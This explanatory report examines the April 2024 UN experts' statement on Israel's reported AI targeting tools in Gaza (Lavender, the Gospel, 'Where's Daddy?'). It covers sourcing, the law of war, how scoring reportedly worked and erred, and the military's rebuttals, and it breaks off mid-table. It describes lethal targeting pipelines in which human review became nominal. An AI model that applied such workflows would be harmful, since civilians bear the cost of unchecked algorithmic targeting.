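# The UN experts' April 2024 statement on AI-assisted targeting and "domicide" in Gaza

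## What the UN experts said and what kind of statement it was

On 15 April 2024, five independent experts appointed by the United Nations Human Rights Council issued a joint press statement on the war in Gaza. They deplored Israel's "purported use of artificial intelligence" and called the mass destruction of Palestinian homes "domicide", a proposed crime that the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court does not name. They were referring to three Israeli military systems. According to Israeli journalists, the Gospel proposes buildings as targets, Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts officers when a marked person has entered the family home.

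### From 7 October to 15 April

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, led an attack on Israel. The attack left 1,208 people dead, most of them civilians, according to a count by the news agency AFP based on official Israeli figures in *Israel must face consequences over Gaza campaign*. The attackers also took more than 250 hostages. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and, later that month, a ground invasion. By the day of the experts' statement, Gaza's health authorities had counted more than 33,200 dead, according to UN News' *Gaza*.

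The reporting on AI came from two small newsrooms. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes +972 Magazine as an independent nonprofit run jointly by Palestinian and Israeli journalists. Local Call, its Hebrew-language sister, started in 2014. Both are open about their politics. The International Press Institute's *Case Study* lists ending the occupation among Local Call's aims, and +972 Magazine describes its founding writers as having a "personal commitment to many of the causes they were writing about". Those commitments are a reason to examine their evidence closely but not a good reason to dismiss it, since their sources were Israeli intelligence officers.

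According to the chronology in Common Dreams, the two outlets wrote about the Gospel four months before they wrote about Lavender. The article that prompted the experts' statement, Abraham's (2024) *‘Lavender’*, appeared on 3 April 2024. It drew on six unnamed officers who had served in the war and reported that, in the war's first weeks, the army "almost completely relied on Lavender" to mark suspected militants. The Guardian also ran a story, but Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared its accounts with the paper, so the two articles do not provide two separate sets of witnesses.

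The experts' statement came twelve days after Abraham's article. On the evening the article appeared, the Israeli military denied that it used AI to designate people as targets, The Washington Times (2024) reported. On 5 April it repeated the denial and described a "database" for analysts, according to an AFP report that the Inquirer carried. Two days later, the military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender in collecting and analysing intelligence, according to UPI (2024).

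Two parts of the UN with more institutional standing than the five experts also spoke on 5 April. In *Secretary-General's Press Encounter on Gaza*, Secretary-General Guterres said he was "deeply troubled by reports" that the bombing campaign used AI to identify targets, particularly in crowded residential areas, resulting in many civilian casualties. He attributed the factual claims to reports, but stated as his own view that no part of a life-and-death decision should be left to "the cold calculation of algorithms".

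The same day, the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, adopted resolution 55/28, *Human rights situation in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, including East Jerusalem* (2024). Most of the attention went to its call for a halt to arms sales to Israel. AFP, in *UN rights council demands halt to arms sales to Israel*, reported a vote of 28 to 6 with 13 abstentions and quoted Israel's ambassador calling the text "a stain" on the Council and the UN. In another clause, quoted by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the Council condemned the use of AI in military decision-making that "may contribute to the commission of international crimes". The clause doesn't name any system or make any finding about how one worked.

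### Who signed, and in what capacity

Five UN experts signed the published statement, each with a different mandate: Balakrishnan Rajagopal (the right to adequate housing), Francesca Albanese (human rights in the Palestinian territory that Israel has occupied since 1967), Reem Alsalem (violence against women and girls), Michael Fakhri (the right to food) and Paula Gaviria Betancur (the human rights of internally displaced people). None of these mandates is specifically about weapons or military technology. Ben Saul, whose mandate covers human rights and counter-terrorism, had commented on the Lavender reporting within a day, according to TBS's *Israel accused of ‘AI-assisted genocide’ in Gaza* (2024), but he did not sign the statement.

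All five were Special Rapporteurs, outside experts each assigned to monitor one theme or one country. The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains the system in *Independent Human Rights Experts* (February 2025). Candidates apply for an opening, a committee with one member from each of the UN's five regional groups helps the Human Rights Council's president choose among them, and the Council approves the choice. Nobody may hold a mandate for more than six years. Rapporteurs visit countries, write to governments about alleged violations, produce studies and campaign publicly on their subjects. They work independently of the UN, which covers some of their expenses but pays them no salary.

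The statement is the opinion of five qualified people, published on UN letterhead. It does not commit the Secretary-General, the UN human rights office or the Council's member states, and it has no legal force. The text ends with a note that the experts "serve in their individual capacity". The same note describes their system as one of "fact-finding and monitoring", which could lead a reader to think the statement was based on an inquiry, but the experts mention none. They do not name their source for the AI claims, but it is easy to identify because Abraham's article was the first public account of "Where's Daddy?", which the experts name.

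The UN Human Rights Council's *Code of Conduct for Special Procedures Mandate-Holders of the Human Rights Council* (2007) sets the rules for such experts. They must cross-check facts as best they can, but their standard of evidence need only suit the "non-judicial character" of their conclusions. A formal letter of allegation should not rest on media reports alone. This restriction does not apply to press statements, and this one relies only on media reports for its claims about AI.

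The statement is harder to defend under another article of the code, which requires rapporteurs to "indicate fairly what responses were given by the concerned State" when they make public statements about alleged violations. By 15 April the military's denial had been public for twelve days, but the five experts left it out. The words "purported", "alleged" and "if proven true" show that the matter is open, but they don't show what Israel disputes, which the experts could have explained in one sentence.

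### The argument about AI

Without its figures, the AI argument comes down to four steps:

1. Six months of war destroyed a larger share of Gaza's housing and civilian infrastructure than "any conflict in memory" had destroyed elsewhere.
2. AI systems "seem to have been largely relied upon for target selection" in the first six weeks, when more than 15,000 people died.
3. The people directing the strikes lowered the care they took to avoid or limit civilian harm.
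4. The AI systems and the lowered care together "contribute to explaining" how many people died and how many homes were lost.

The experts assert the first step outright. They give damage estimates for Gaza but no figures for any other war, so readers must trust the comparison or check it elsewhere. The second step relies on the officers Abraham interviewed, and adds that heavy reliance on AI and heavy loss of life fell in the same weeks. That timing is consistent with the software driving up the toll, but equally consistent with commanders deciding to bomb on a huge scale and using software to keep up. The fourth step is a modest claim, since a factor can help explain a death toll without being its main cause.

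The condition appears in only one sentence, where the experts wrote that, "if proven true", the "shocking revelations" about the three systems, "combined with lowered human due diligence", contribute to explaining the deaths and destruction. Grammatically, the condition applies to the revelations about AI, but it is unclear whether it also covers the lowered diligence. Abraham had reported the lowered diligence too, from the same officers, so a cautious reader should probably treat it as equally unproven, but the sentence can be read as taking it for granted.

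### Three rules the experts did not name

The experts also singled out the "alleged use of AI to target 'family homes'" of suspected Hamas members, typically at night and with unguided bombs. They singled out, too, the bombing of "power targets", high-rises and public buildings that the military reportedly struck mainly for the effect on the population. Their complaints correspond to the three basic rules of the law of war, which the International Committee of the Red Cross sets out (ICRC 2017), though the experts cited no rule in describing either practice.

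*Distinction* allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. A civilian train can be a military objective if it carries weapons and fighters, but not if it carries only commuters. The experts' complaint about power targets falls under this rule. They wrote that buildings "that were not legitimate military targets were apparently bombed" to shock the population and put pressure on Hamas. If that is right, the strikes were unlawful whether a person or an AI system chose the buildings.

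*Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the likely civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A sniper on the roof of an apartment block is a lawful target, but bringing down the block on forty families to kill one sniper would almost certainly be excessive. The complaint about family homes is mostly about proportionality. It is also harder to prove from a death toll, because proportionality depends on what the attacker expected before the attack, and the experts were arguing largely from its results.

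*Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and limit civilian harm. An officer who learns that a commander is in a certain house should check that it is the right house, and should wait to strike him on an empty road if that would achieve the same thing. "Lowered human due diligence" is an accusation under this rule. It is the accusation most directly tied to how the software works, because how much an officer has to check depends partly on how often the software is wrong.

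### The charge of crimes

Elsewhere in the statement, the experts wrote that the "systematic and widespread destruction" of housing, services and infrastructure "represents a crime against humanity, a domicide", along with numerous war crimes and acts of genocide. This charge is unconditional and does not mention AI. The experts based it on the destruction itself and on what they took to be its purpose. As evidence of that purpose, they cited Israeli officials who had joined calls for Palestinians to leave Gaza and for new settlements there, and the enthusiasm of former US officials for "Gaza beachfront" property. They concluded there was "little doubt" that Israel's intent went far beyond defeating Hamas.

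The experts' case on crimes therefore does not depend on their claims about Lavender. Even if those claims were all true, the experts would still need to show intent, which for genocide means an intent to destroy a group as such. Remarks by former officials of another government are weak evidence of what Israel intended. Remarks by serving Israeli officials are better evidence, but the experts did not name the officials or connect their remarks to any order to bomb.

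On war crimes and acts of genocide, the experts referred readers to a recent report by Albanese, the rapporteur on the occupied territory and one of the five experts. The Geneva Observer's *#175 The G|O Briefing, March 28, 2024* (2024) reported that her accusation of genocide had already led to a "stormy session" of the Council in late March. Citing one's own longer work is normal, and four colleagues also signed the statement, but the citation does not give the claim a second source.

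### How governments and the press received it

Israel does not appear to have answered the 15 April statement directly, but it had already criticised such statements in general. On 21 March a legal adviser at its Geneva mission, Cytrin (2024), in *Item 5*, told the Council that rapporteurs were issuing press releases based on "unchecked, unreliable information", and that some were signing statements on Israel unrelated to their mandates. The complaint about mandates is weak here, since the rapporteurs on housing, displacement and the occupied territory were signing a text about destroyed homes. The complaint about unchecked information has some force against the AI passages, which relied on press reports that the experts do not appear to have checked themselves.

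Three weeks after the statement, Israel replied more sharply to a different press release, which dealt with mass graves and allegations of sexual assault. The State of Israel's *Response to Press Release Issued by some HRC Mandate Holders* (2024) accused the "so-called human rights experts" of "parroting the agenda of a terrorist organization". Israel also criticised the UN's own human rights office, not just unpaid outside experts. When the office published a report on the war in June, the State of Israel's *Israel Responds to OHCHR Thematic Report* (2024) rejected its facts and conclusions and complained of "hindsight". In October Israel's Geneva mission called Albanese a "political activist", according to Dawn's *Israel slams UN expert over ‘eradication’ of Palestinians claim* (2024).

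Kataeb's *UN Experts Decry Israel’s Reported Use of AI in Gaza ‘Domicide’* reports that White House spokesman John Kirby told CNN in April that the United States was looking into the underlying articles and had not verified them. It also mentions the Israeli denial, which the experts had not mentioned. It then introduces Guterres's remarks with "meanwhile", as though he were joining in, but he had made them ten days earlier.

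The same story left out "if proven true". UN News also omitted the conditional sentence, though its article kept the word "alleged", and ran the headline "rights experts condemn AI role in destruction by Israeli military". *UN rights experts deplore Israel’s use of AI in Gaza’s destruction*, from Pakistan's state news agency, APP, used "purported" in its first line but not in its headline. The New Arab's *UN experts condemn Israel's use of AI in war on Gaza* (2024) also had an unqualified headline, but the article quoted the condition in full.

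The Turkish news agency Anadolu also kept the condition, but The Express Tribune ran its story under the headline *UN experts denounce use of purported AI to commit 'domicide' in Gaza* (2024), which made AI the instrument of the crime, a link the experts had not drawn. The account furthest from the experts' statement is in an OECD incident database. The machine-written summary in *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* omits the condition and says that the "AI-driven attacks" themselves "are described as crimes against humanity and potential genocide".

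## How Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" were reported to work

The three systems the experts named produce different outputs, but all are decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people to approve. None of them fires a weapon, and Human Rights Watch (2024), which analysed the Israeli military's digital tools in Gaza, does not class them as autonomous weapons.

The six officers who spoke to Abraham said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Anyone who scored above a cut-off became a potential target.

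The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence said its recommendations included the private homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that the "machine", as he called it, produced 100 new targets a day in the May 2021 war, whereas the army had once produced 50 a year. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military credited the system with finding targets quickly and reducing civilian casualties.

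"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses such a tool but could not confirm any other technical details.

The division between people and buildings may be less clear in practice. The Jerusalem Post's summary of a separate Washington Post investigation from December 2024 describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that took in estimates from various algorithms and that analysts could query. If so, Lavender's scores may have been one of its inputs.

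### From a phone record to an air strike

None of the officers Abraham interviewed described a strike from the first data to the bombing, but their accounts fit together well enough to show how the process worked for a junior suspect. In earlier wars the army would probably not have bombed his home. It reserved such strikes for senior commanders because they often killed a whole family. An officer first had to establish the man's rank, his address and when he was home. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank, and the list of targets grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands.

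The process started with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. According to the Washington Post's sources, a man's score could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his address and phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. Some of the data was hard for software to interpret. Hamas members used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and an internal audit found that one system could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit.

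Officers then chose the score at which a suspect became a target, and they sometimes changed it. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, told Abraham that on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the army also broadened its definition of a Hamas operative, and the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

A human check came next. For a junior suspect, B. said he spent about 20 seconds making sure the target was a man, usually by the voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant Lavender had made a mistake, but the check would not catch a civilian man marked by mistake. The military says an analyst independently verifies every target.

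The suspect's name then went into "Where's Daddy?" or a similar tracking program. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. When the suspect appeared to be at home, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing.

Before a strike, the army needed a collateral damage estimate, the number of civilians it expected to harm. The officers told Abraham that software took the house's pre-war number of residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents counted as five people. To save time, nobody watched the house to check who was there. The method badly undercounts people when displaced families move in together, and one officer described bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

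The Washington Post's sources described a more elaborate method of estimating civilian presence, which combined drone footage with phone signals. Human Rights Watch found data that the military had apparently put online by mistake, with population figures for each of 620 blocks of Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census. It could not establish for certain how the military used the data, but the data suggests that the army was estimating civilian presence by area.

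The officer compared the estimate with an allowance. One of Abraham's sources put the limit for a junior suspect at 20 civilians and another at 15. B. said it was 15 in the first week, dropped to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack", and then rose again. For battalion and brigade commanders, the army approved more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions, and one source put the figure at about 300 for the strike on Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October 2023. The American general Peter Gersten said that in the campaign against Islamic State the allowance for a low-level commander was typically zero. The Washington Post's sources also said the Israeli military had "significantly expanded" the civilian casualties it would accept, according to All Israel News' *IDF soldiers say AI system known as 'the Gospel' has led*. Their account supports the reported increase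 but not the particular numbers.

Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, because guided ones were expensive and in short supply. An unguided bomb usually brought down the whole house. This policy protected junior suspects who lived in high-rises, because killing them there would have required a guided bomb.

Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. An officer told Abraham about one case in which the target was at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then the target had moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the building.

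### How the software learned, and why it made mistakes

The best evidence on the scoring comes from the army. In February 2023 the head of the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, spoke at a conference at Tel Aviv University. He was identified only as Colonel Yoav. The Jerusalem Post reported at the time that he described starting from a known group, working out its members' close contacts, calculating "relevant features" and ranking the results. He said these methods had helped produce 200 new targets during the fighting of May 2021. Abraham later obtained footage of the talk and the slides, and reported on them in April 2024. The slides showed software that learned the features of known Hamas operatives and then rated other Palestinians by their resemblance to those operatives.

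The colonel did not name Lavender in the quoted remarks. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing Lavender or another tool built on the same technology, and it identifies the technique as positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary spam filter learns from examples of both spam and legitimate messages. By contrast, an intelligence agency has a list of known militants but no list of confirmed civilians, only a large unsorted population. The software therefore looks for features that distinguish the known militants from everyone else and gives high scores to other people who share them.

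How well this works depends on how the known militants got onto the list. Let *p(x)* be the probability that a person with features *x* is a militant, and *e(x)* the probability that a militant with those features is already on the list. If everyone on the list really is a militant, the probability that a person with features *x* is on it is

*e(x)* × *p(x)*.

The software can measure this product directly, but the army wants to know *p(x)*. If *e(x)* is the same for everybody, the product still ranks people in the right order. If it varies, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose one man in five is a militant in each of two neighbourhoods, and the army has already identified half the militants in the first but only one in twenty in the second. The list then includes 10% of the men in the first neighbourhood and 1% in the second. Software that treats the list as a fair sample will rate men from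 the first neighbourhood as ten times as suspicious, only because the army has looked harder there.

According to *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the technique, engineers can correct for this if they understand how the examples were chosen. If they don't, they need further assumptions. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, wrote that most such data suffers from selection bias, for instance because the known examples were the easiest to find or the most obvious. The bias looks serious in Gaza. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, so the known examples were presumably weighted towards more senior men, yet the army was using them to find junior ones. It is not publicly known whether Unit 8200 corrected for that.

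Some of the training examples may have been mislabelled. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that the team had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. Software trained on rescue workers' call patterns will find other people with similar patterns. Correcting for selection bias would not fix this, because the error is in the labels.

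Phones caused a different kind of error. Lavender could correctly link a phone number to a militant and still lead to the wrong man being bombed, because the militant had given the phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. B. said this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. Human Rights Watch also argues that neither phone-mast data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough alone to justify a precision attack, and Gaza's power cuts and damaged network made the mast data worse.

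War also changes what the clues mean. Frequent changes of phone and address may be unusual in peacetime, but new addresses became ordinary after 13 October 2023, when Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. Unless the engineers adjusted the scoring, some clues used to identify militants would then also have matched displaced people.

### What the 10% measured

The error rate came from a check the army did about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had marked each person.

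Checking a random sample by hand is a reasonable way to estimate an error rate. At its peak the list held 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. Chance alone makes that figure approximate. With a sample of 300, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The changing cut-off score is a bigger source of doubt. The people added when the army lowered it had lower scores, so if the scores were at all informative, Lavender was wrong about them more often. None of the officers said what the cut-off was when the army took its sample. If it was higher than when the number of marked people peaked, the estimate of 3,700 errors is too low.

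What the checkers counted as correct also matters. "Affiliation with Hamas" is a loose test in a territory where Hamas ran the government as well as an armed force. A checker who shared the training team's loose definition would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result, though the rule of distinction would normally protect him. The totals may reflect this looseness. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, while the November 2023 investigation gave Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership in Gaza as about 30,000. Islamic Jihad members may account for the difference, but for these figures to be right, Lavender would still have had to find nearly every militant in Gaza. That is hard to believe, because the software was still confusing people with their brothers.

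The 10% is the share of the people Lavender marked who were marked wrongly. On the same figures, these 3,700 people are about 0.16% of Gaza's civilian population. The 10% is the relevant figure for an officer reviewing a name on the list, because the duty of precaution requires him to verify that particular target.

At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. This is only an illustration, because B. was describing his own routine and said that he and his colleagues had checked more thoroughly at first.

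If the reported allowances are right, the number of civilians the army allowed each strike to kill was probably a greater danger to civilians than misidentification. Out of ten junior suspects, on average one would be the wrong man. At the lower of the two reported limits, the army would have considered it lawful to kill up to 150 civilians in strikes on all ten. That is a maximum, not an average, but it would have applied even if Lavender had made no errors.

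### What six officers could know

All six officers had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. They were not uniformly hostile to the software. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another officer defended accepting the errors because checking every junior suspect would take too long. But not every claim in the article comes from all six:

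| Claim | Officers who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four |
| A check took about 20 seconds | One |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior suspect | Two, with different figures |
| The army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects | Three |
| The army bombed a house when the target was out | Three |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One |

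The officers also disagreed about timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only the first week or two. Yet the approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and another officer said that the tracking programs did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. Perhaps the officers served in different units or remembered different phases, so one officer's account may not reflect the practice of the whole army throughout the war. Abraham and Szor (2026) have since presented further testimony in the film *‘NAZA’*.

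The officers could know their orders, how they checked a name and what allowance applied that day, but they could not say how many of the 37,000 the army struck. B. spoke of "thousands" killed, and another officer said 36,000 more targets were waiting.

In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn whether it had killed the target and how many civilians had died with him. The officers told Abraham that the army skipped this step for junior suspects to save time, so they usually did not know who had died, and often did not know whether the suspect was among the dead. The army lost its best chance of finding out whether the 10% error rate was still accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, found no sign of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

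## The Israeli military's reply and what counts as a human decision

The Israeli military rejects the officers' account and has been explaining why since April 2024. Most of its explanations describe what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. The two sides contradict each other less often than it seems, because both could be accurate if the army was breaking its own rules.

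### "Simply a database"

In April 2024 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in a written reply that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-checking intelligence on members of armed groups, and not a list of people the army could attack. The IDF said analysts had to examine each target independently and commanders had to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It added that a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict the officers who said the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects.

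The military wrote that it has no AI that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts who is one. This is hard to accept, because the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, a colonel, had described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. A ranking may not "identify" anyone until an analyst confirms it, but a score for how likely someone is to be a militant is surely a prediction. The colonel never named Lavender, but the denial covers every system. It could still be literally true if the army had stopped using his software.

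The IDF (2024) followed in June with a longer paper on its data technologies. It last updated the paper on 19 October 2026, so some of the wording may not date from the original. According to the current version, the Gospel "suggests" buildings or other objects that deserve an analyst's attention. The analyst examines the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised officer must approve the result. Neither the Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for choosing a target.

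This is a fair description of a decision-support system, and it is close to the account of the officers Abraham interviewed, who also said that a person approved every target. They complained that this approval had become a formality, but the paper concentrates on denying that the tools select targets "autonomously", which was not their main complaint. Neither the April reply nor the June paper mentions "Where's Daddy?". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) noted that the military did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

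### NAZA and the seven stages

The argument started again on 10 September 2026, when Abraham and Szor's documentary *NAZA* opened at the Venice Film Festival. The film is based on interviews with 24 anonymous Israeli military personnel, most of them intelligence officers, who described a system that used data from thousands of hacked phones. The words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, could be enough to trigger a strike, according to *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. One interviewee said commanders had approved a strike they expected to kill about 500 civilians.

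Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reported that the military called the 500 figure "completely false" and said it had never approved a strike expected to kill "anything near that number". The military also objected that nobody could check who the interviewees were or whether they had served.

On 24 September an unnamed military official gave a fuller answer, which appeared in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026). The official said that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had all worked in the first:

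1. Analysts gather and cross-check intelligence.
2. A separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate a target.
3. Planners outside intelligence choose the munition, the timing and the desired effect.
4. Independent military lawyers review the plan, and may impose conditions or send it back.
5. An operational commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, then approves, restricts or rejects the strike.
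6. Officers check fresh surveillance or intelligence before the strike, and may change or cancel it.
7. A separate unit assesses the results.

The official argued that an analyst might remember a high early estimate of civilian deaths and never learn that planners later reduced it by changing the weapon or the time of the strike. This is a reasonable objection to the 500 claim if the interviewee saw only the first estimate. It is weaker against claims about the early stages themselves, such as how long an analyst spent on a name, because the people who did that work are the best available witnesses to it.

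The claim that all 24 interviewees worked in stage one is also hard to reconcile with the military's complaint about their anonymity. If the military can't establish who they were, it can only infer their stage from what they talked about. By October it claimed only that the interviewees "usually" spoke about the early stages.

The military issued its formal rebuttal on 1 October. Ben Kimon (2026) quoted its seven points in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. In three of them, the military said that its binding directives distinguish fighters from civilians, that they have never automatically authorised strikes putting a fixed number of civilians at risk, and that an evacuation warning does not entitle anyone to disregard the people who stay behind. These statements do not establish how officers applied the directives or counted the people who stayed.

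In its remaining four points, which are about events, the military said that it never approved a strike expected to kill anywhere near 500 civilians, that AI never independently selected targets, that Lavender is a database to assist analysts, and that the army does assess the aftermath of its strikes. It cited reviews of "hundreds of incidents" during the war. The army could have conducted hundreds of reviews and still skipped the follow-up for junior suspects, as the officers claim, since it reportedly marked tens of thousands of people.

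The military had not been given a copy of the film, so it relied on a representative who attended a public screening, on press coverage and on the filmmakers' statements, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). It complained that Abraham and Szor had not put their allegations to it before release. If that is true, it is a real fault in the journalism. The military also made a good point about the title, which is its acronym for collateral damage. The law requires an army to estimate civilian harm, so an estimate alone is not evidence of indifference, and the military should be judged on what the commander does with it.

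In its rebuttal, the military also complained that the film left out planners, legal advisers and the commanders who approve or reject strikes, according to Shapiro's *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (2026). The Guardian, which helped produce the film, disputes this. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available* (2026), the newspaper says that some interviewees took part in several stages, including the final approval of strikes, and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. Maariv's *אחרי תגובת צה"ל* reports that the Guardian put the number of sources at more than 100 and called the description of the 24 as junior officers "false".

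Abraham and Szor describe one officer who listened to families going about their evening and then "gave the clearance to bomb them". The phrase sounds like final approval, but it might mean confirming in stage six that the target was at home, after a commander had already approved the strike. The Guardian's claim is more specific, but the newspaper is defending its own film, and outsiders can't easily check classified documents.

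### The figures the military has not released

The military could settle much of this with its own records. When the film went online on 7 December 2026, i24NEWS reported that the military had not said how many civilians and combatants died in the disputed strikes, or how often officers overrode the AI tools.

The override rate would be especially useful. If Lavender was wrong about one name in ten, as the army's own sample suggested, a working check should have rejected about a tenth of its names. A much lower rate would mean that most of the errors got through. Officials quoted in Ynet's *IDF* said that the army had rejected hundreds of targets to protect civilians and hostages, and that any officer in the process could halt a strike. But those rejections didn't concern mistaken identity, and calculating a rate would also require the number of targets the army approved.

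Sympathetic journalists have also failed to get details from the military. The editor Zvika Klein calls the IDF "the most humane army in the world". In The Jerusalem Post's *Who is responsible for answering lingering IDF questions on Gaza strikes?*, he described asking in December 2024 about two strikes that had killed the Hamas commanders Ibrahim Biari and Wisam Farhat. The military explained its procedures and said it had no fixed casualty ratios. Klein's correspondent asked about the two strikes themselves at least three times and had received no details by September 2026.

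### Two meanings of "20 civilians"

Officers who spoke to Abraham described an allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior suspect, and an interviewee in *NAZA* gave figures of 20 for a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander. The unnamed official told i24NEWS that the interviewee had probably misunderstood. According to the official, the number was a threshold above which a more senior commander had to authorise the strike, not permission to kill that many people.

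Suppose the army expects a strike on a junior suspect to kill 12 civilians. If the figure of 20 is a permission, the strike goes ahead. If it is a threshold, a relatively junior officer may approve the strike, but must first decide whether 12 deaths would be excessive for this particular man. The paperwork could look identical in both cases, so the best evidence of whether officers made that judgment would be how often they refused strikes expected to kill fewer than 20 civilians.

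No such figures are public, but B., the senior officer who used Lavender, said that attacking became much harder when the limit dropped to five. If officers had already been refusing many strikes on proportionality grounds, a lower limit should have mattered less. His remark therefore suggests that officers held back mostly because of the limit. But he is only one source, and having to get a senior commander to sign would also make attacking harder.

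The New York Times reported on 26 December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The reported order set a threshold for who could approve a strike and allowed those officers to do so without anyone else's consent. The IDF (2025) answered a month later that the claims about its conduct contained inaccuracies or lacked context. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* was harsher, accusing the newspaper of "dubious inferences" about how a law-abiding military wages war, though it conceded that the article offered important insights.

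The Israeli newspaper Haaretz published another investigation by Yaniv Kubovich on 12 October 2026. According to a summary in the Palestinian Information Center's *من “نازا” إلى غرف القصف* (2026), a partisan source, a drone operator said that from the start of the war his unit could carry out strikes expected to harm 20 uninvolved people without approval from a senior officer outside the strike cell. The witnesses described thresholds of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 people, with larger numbers requiring approval from more senior officers, up to the chief of staff.

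This supports the official's claim that thresholds existed, but not the idea that they were harmless. A strike cell that can approve 20 expected civilian casualties on its own has considerable discretion, and the people using it are under pressure to strike. Even The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, an article generally favourable to the military, refers to a formula for "acceptable collateral damage", though it says the formula was never meant to produce automatic approval. The military may therefore be right that the number did not authorise strikes automatically, and the officers may still be right that it worked as an allowance in practice.

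Haaretz's witnesses also described a strike that needed the chief of staff's personal approval. On 31 October 2023 the army was looking for Biari, one of the two commanders Klein had asked about, in the Jabalia refugee camp. Intelligence indicated that he was underground, but not which of several large buildings he was under. One soldier said that the army decided to bring down all the buildings above the tunnel, knowing that people lived there, and did not evacuate them because he might escape. Another said that the estimate was 250 to 300 people, so the decision went to the chief of staff.

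The military told Haaretz that it had replanned the strike several times to reduce the harm, that its estimates had not been in the hundreds, and that tunnels it did not know about had brought down additional buildings. The two sides contradict each other about a named target on a known date, and the written estimate would show who is right. An estimate of 250 to 300 would not prove the film's claim about 500, but it would make the denial of "anything near that number" seem somewhat slanted in the army's favor.

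### What the person approving a strike knew

The Israeli military most often answers that people, not AI, make the decisions. This is probably true, since nobody in this dispute has described a strike that no human approved. But a person can approve a strike while deciding very little. A more demanding test is whether that person could refuse, and had enough information and time to find a reason to refuse.

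A strike on a suspected militant at home raises four questions: whether he is the man the intelligence refers to (identity), whether he is a fighter (status), whether he is in the house (presence), and who else is there (bystanders). The table compares a weapon that attacks by itself, a proposal that people check properly, and a proposal that an officer approves in seconds, as Abraham's sources described.

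| | Weapon that attacks by itself | Proposal checked properly | Proposal approved in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | No person checks the individual | An analyst confirms it from separate sources | The officer knows the voice is male |
| Status | The software applies a category set in advance | An analyst examines the reasons for the score and looks for evidence against it | The officer trusts the score |
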